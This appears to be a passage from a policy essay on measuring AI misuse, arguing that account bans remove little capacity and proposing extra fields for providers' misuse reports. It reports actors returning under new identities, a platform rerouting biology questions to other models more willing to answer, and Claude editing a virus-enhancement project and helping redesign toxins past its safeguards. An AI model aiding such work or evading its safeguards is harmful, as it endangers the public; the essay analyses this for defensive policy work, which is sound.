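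### What a ban removes

When Anthropic writes that it "disrupted" a weapons project, it means it banned every account it could link to the people involved. It says the bans shut down the whole operation in each of these cases. That claim is too strong, because the Yemeni missile developers kept their offline simulation toolkit, and the surveillance platform kept running after Anthropic banned the Malian consultant.

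Other actors come back. In May 2026, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. It found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks the platform had relied on, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected.

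Using new identities, the platform's operator regained access within days and was developing the platform again within weeks. The scientists continued to reach Claude, and the virus project advanced, with Claude helping to edit its research outputs. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' models that were more likely to answer them, and Claude wrote much of the code for this change.

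The safeguards built into Claude seem to have limited this project more than the ban did. They had blocked every exchange Anthropic found about the original grant application, and they would still apply to a user who returned under another name. But they did not stop Claude from editing the project's later documents, and they could not block requests the platform sent elsewhere.

Larger organisations can prepare for a ban. Anthropic says the Chinese technology company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly moved its traffic to a second set of accounts when the first was banned. Actors also move between providers. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed that year was linked to an actor OpenAI had banned in 2024. Anthropic found its Kenyan case after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender.

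A simple calculation shows how much the time to return matters:

share of time without the model = days to return / (days to return + days until the next ban)

If an actor returns after 3 days and the provider takes another 30 days to find them, the actor goes without the model only 9 per cent of the time. If the actor takes 60 days to return, the share rises to 67 per cent. Even then, the actor loses only the help the model gave.

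The number of disruptions is a poor measure of success. A provider that banned the same group five times could report five disruptions, while permanently stopping a more dangerous group would count as one. The total would also rise if misuse became more common. Providers could instead report how many banned actors they later found again, how long each took to return, and what tools each had kept. These figures would still miss actors who moved to open-weight models, so an actor's disappearance would not show that they had stopped.

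Bans are still worthwhile. The Malian consultant lost an engineering assistant, which will make any improvements to the platform harder. A provider can also learn from actors who return, as Anthropic did when the research platform's later activity clarified its May findings.

Publicity can sometimes remove capacity that a ban does not. Closing the ChatGPT accounts behind "Dark Clark" did not remove its unwitting local researchers, but some may resign now that OpenAI has publicly identified who was probably paying them. Publicity is unlikely to have the same effect on the Chinese police officers, because they already know whom they work for.

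### Matching the measure to the decision

Seismologists describe an earthquake by its magnitude, which reflects the energy it released, and by its intensity, which is how strongly it shook a particular place. Nobody has to choose between them, because a scientist studying the fault and a rescue team choosing a town need to know different things. The same applies to misuse:

| Decision | Most useful measure |
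|---|---|
| Notifying victims | Harm to identifiable people, including harm that seems likely soon |
| Banning accounts | Evidence of a breach of the rules, with time to return as a guide to further effort |
| Warning governments | Capacity, with a separate judgement of intent |
| Setting legal reporting duties | Harm, plus a short list of dangerous events |
| Choosing safeguards for the next model | The difference AI makes, together with the severity of what it could help cause |

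**Notifying victims.** People need to know when a criminal has stolen their data, whatever the size of the criminal's organisation. Anthropic contacted victims of the ShinyHunters break-ins. Notifying victims is harder in its surveillance cases. One user in China got Claude to suggest measures against ten named private citizens, including close monitoring of their movements. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone warned these citizens, and contacting people whose communications the police may be watching could put them in more danger. A provider could more safely warn the organisers of the Vancouver march, whose route a state security bureau had asked about.

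A provider does not need to assess a user's capacity before banning an account for breaking its rules. Someone with three followers who asks for help with harassment has broken them as clearly as a police department that makes the same request. Capacity matters after the ban, when the provider decides how to use its investigators' limited time. They could spend more of it looking for new accounts from an organisation with staff and money, which is more likely to return, and less on an individual who has probably given up.

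Baker's measure is most useful for warning governments. A government that may have to protect dissidents for years needs to know whether it faces a few people with a grudge or a permanent office. Providers have some of this information before governments do, since users describe their jobs and projects to the model. But a warning about capacity alone could mislead, because it leaves out intent. The Chinese user was explicitly hostile, whereas Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm.

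Reach matters here too if a false story is already spreading. Lautman lists Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru among the targets of "Dark Clark". Their governments needed to know quickly which documents were fake and, less urgently, how many people had made them. OpenAI shared information on the case with the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny.

Companies need a legal reporting rule they can apply within days, and courts need to be able to tell whether a company broke it. Thresholds for deaths, losses or people affected are easier to enforce than a count of staff-equivalents. A duty to report any organisation with more than 100 staff-equivalents would meet neither need, because a provider would rarely know the figure and could always defend a lower one.

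A law based only on completed harm would not have covered S2T's surveillance platform, so legislators could also include a few events that a provider can recognise without estimating capacity. For example, a provider might find that a user has built a working system for intercepting a population's communications, or that a state agency is using the model to choose people for detention. The provider could report either finding from the evidence it has and leave government analysts to estimate the size of the organisation.

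**Choosing safeguards for the next model.** A company can control what its own model does, but not an adversary's other resources, such as the size of a police force. It therefore needs to know how much the model would add to what people can already do with other tools. CSET notes that people often treat misuse risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. By that standard, a model that makes propaganda much cheaper may need fewer restrictions than one that helps slightly with a pandemic virus.

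Companies can use misuse reports to decide what to test. Alongside the weapons cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic published new evaluations of how well models can locate people from fragmentary information and engineer drones to hit a moving target. Reports can also show where judging requests one by one fails. In two of the report's biology cases, researchers redesigned toxins with little interference from Claude's safeguards, which Anthropic had designed to stop novices from making known weapons. Similar work could produce either painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concluded that it should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting requires information about the user's institution, so even a decision about a model can depend partly on who is using it.

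### Extra fields for a misuse report

A misuse report that took capacity seriously would not need a new scale. It could keep its present account of what happened and add a few fields to each case. The Malian platform shows what they might contain:

| Field | What to record | Example: the Malian platform |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of staffing | Roles, managers and number of people seen, with any total the users claimed | One consultant seen; the agency's staff unknown |
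| Signs of procedure | Templates, manuals and scheduled work, and whether more than one person used them | The software writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters |
| Duration | First and last known activity, and any earlier campaigns | No dates published |
| Ability without the model | What the actor could probably have done with other tools, and how investigators judged this | One person would have struggled to build it; the agency might have bought a similar system |
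| What survived the ban | Tools and access the actor kept, and the date of any return | The whole platform, running on a local model |
| Confidence | A separate level for each entry, with its source | High that the platform survived the ban; low on what the agency could have done otherwise |

Several entries are unknown. Publishing these gaps would show readers that nobody knows how many officers use the platform, and would make them less likely to guess the number from the 25 million SIM cards it can reach.

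Providers already collect much of this evidence. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how accounts in the campaign about data centres asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, write code to manage several social media platforms, and format lists of usernames for worksheets. Those requests are signs that the operation had set procedures. OpenAI would only need to record them the same way in each case for readers to compare operations.

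The fields would have drawbacks. Operators might stop pasting work reports into chatbots if they learned that the reports expose them, and the provider would lose some of its best evidence. Some details could also identify innocent employees or a confidential source. A provider could publish the levels of confidence and a short reason, and show the underlying documents only to outside reviewers who agreed to keep them secret.

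No AI company or public body appears to have adopted a set of fields like this in 2025 or 2026. The OECD's 2025 reporting framework has no field for an actor's staff. Anthropic has applied its definition of uplift and its readiness charts to only some kinds of misuse, and it has no common entry for what an actor could do without Claude.

OpenAI sometimes comments on factors other than reach. In June 2026, it voiced concern about a Category One case. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) highlighted how elaborately the operators had built up the International Burke Institute, despite its small audiences. Readers cannot compare such remarks across cases because OpenAI includes them in only some reports.
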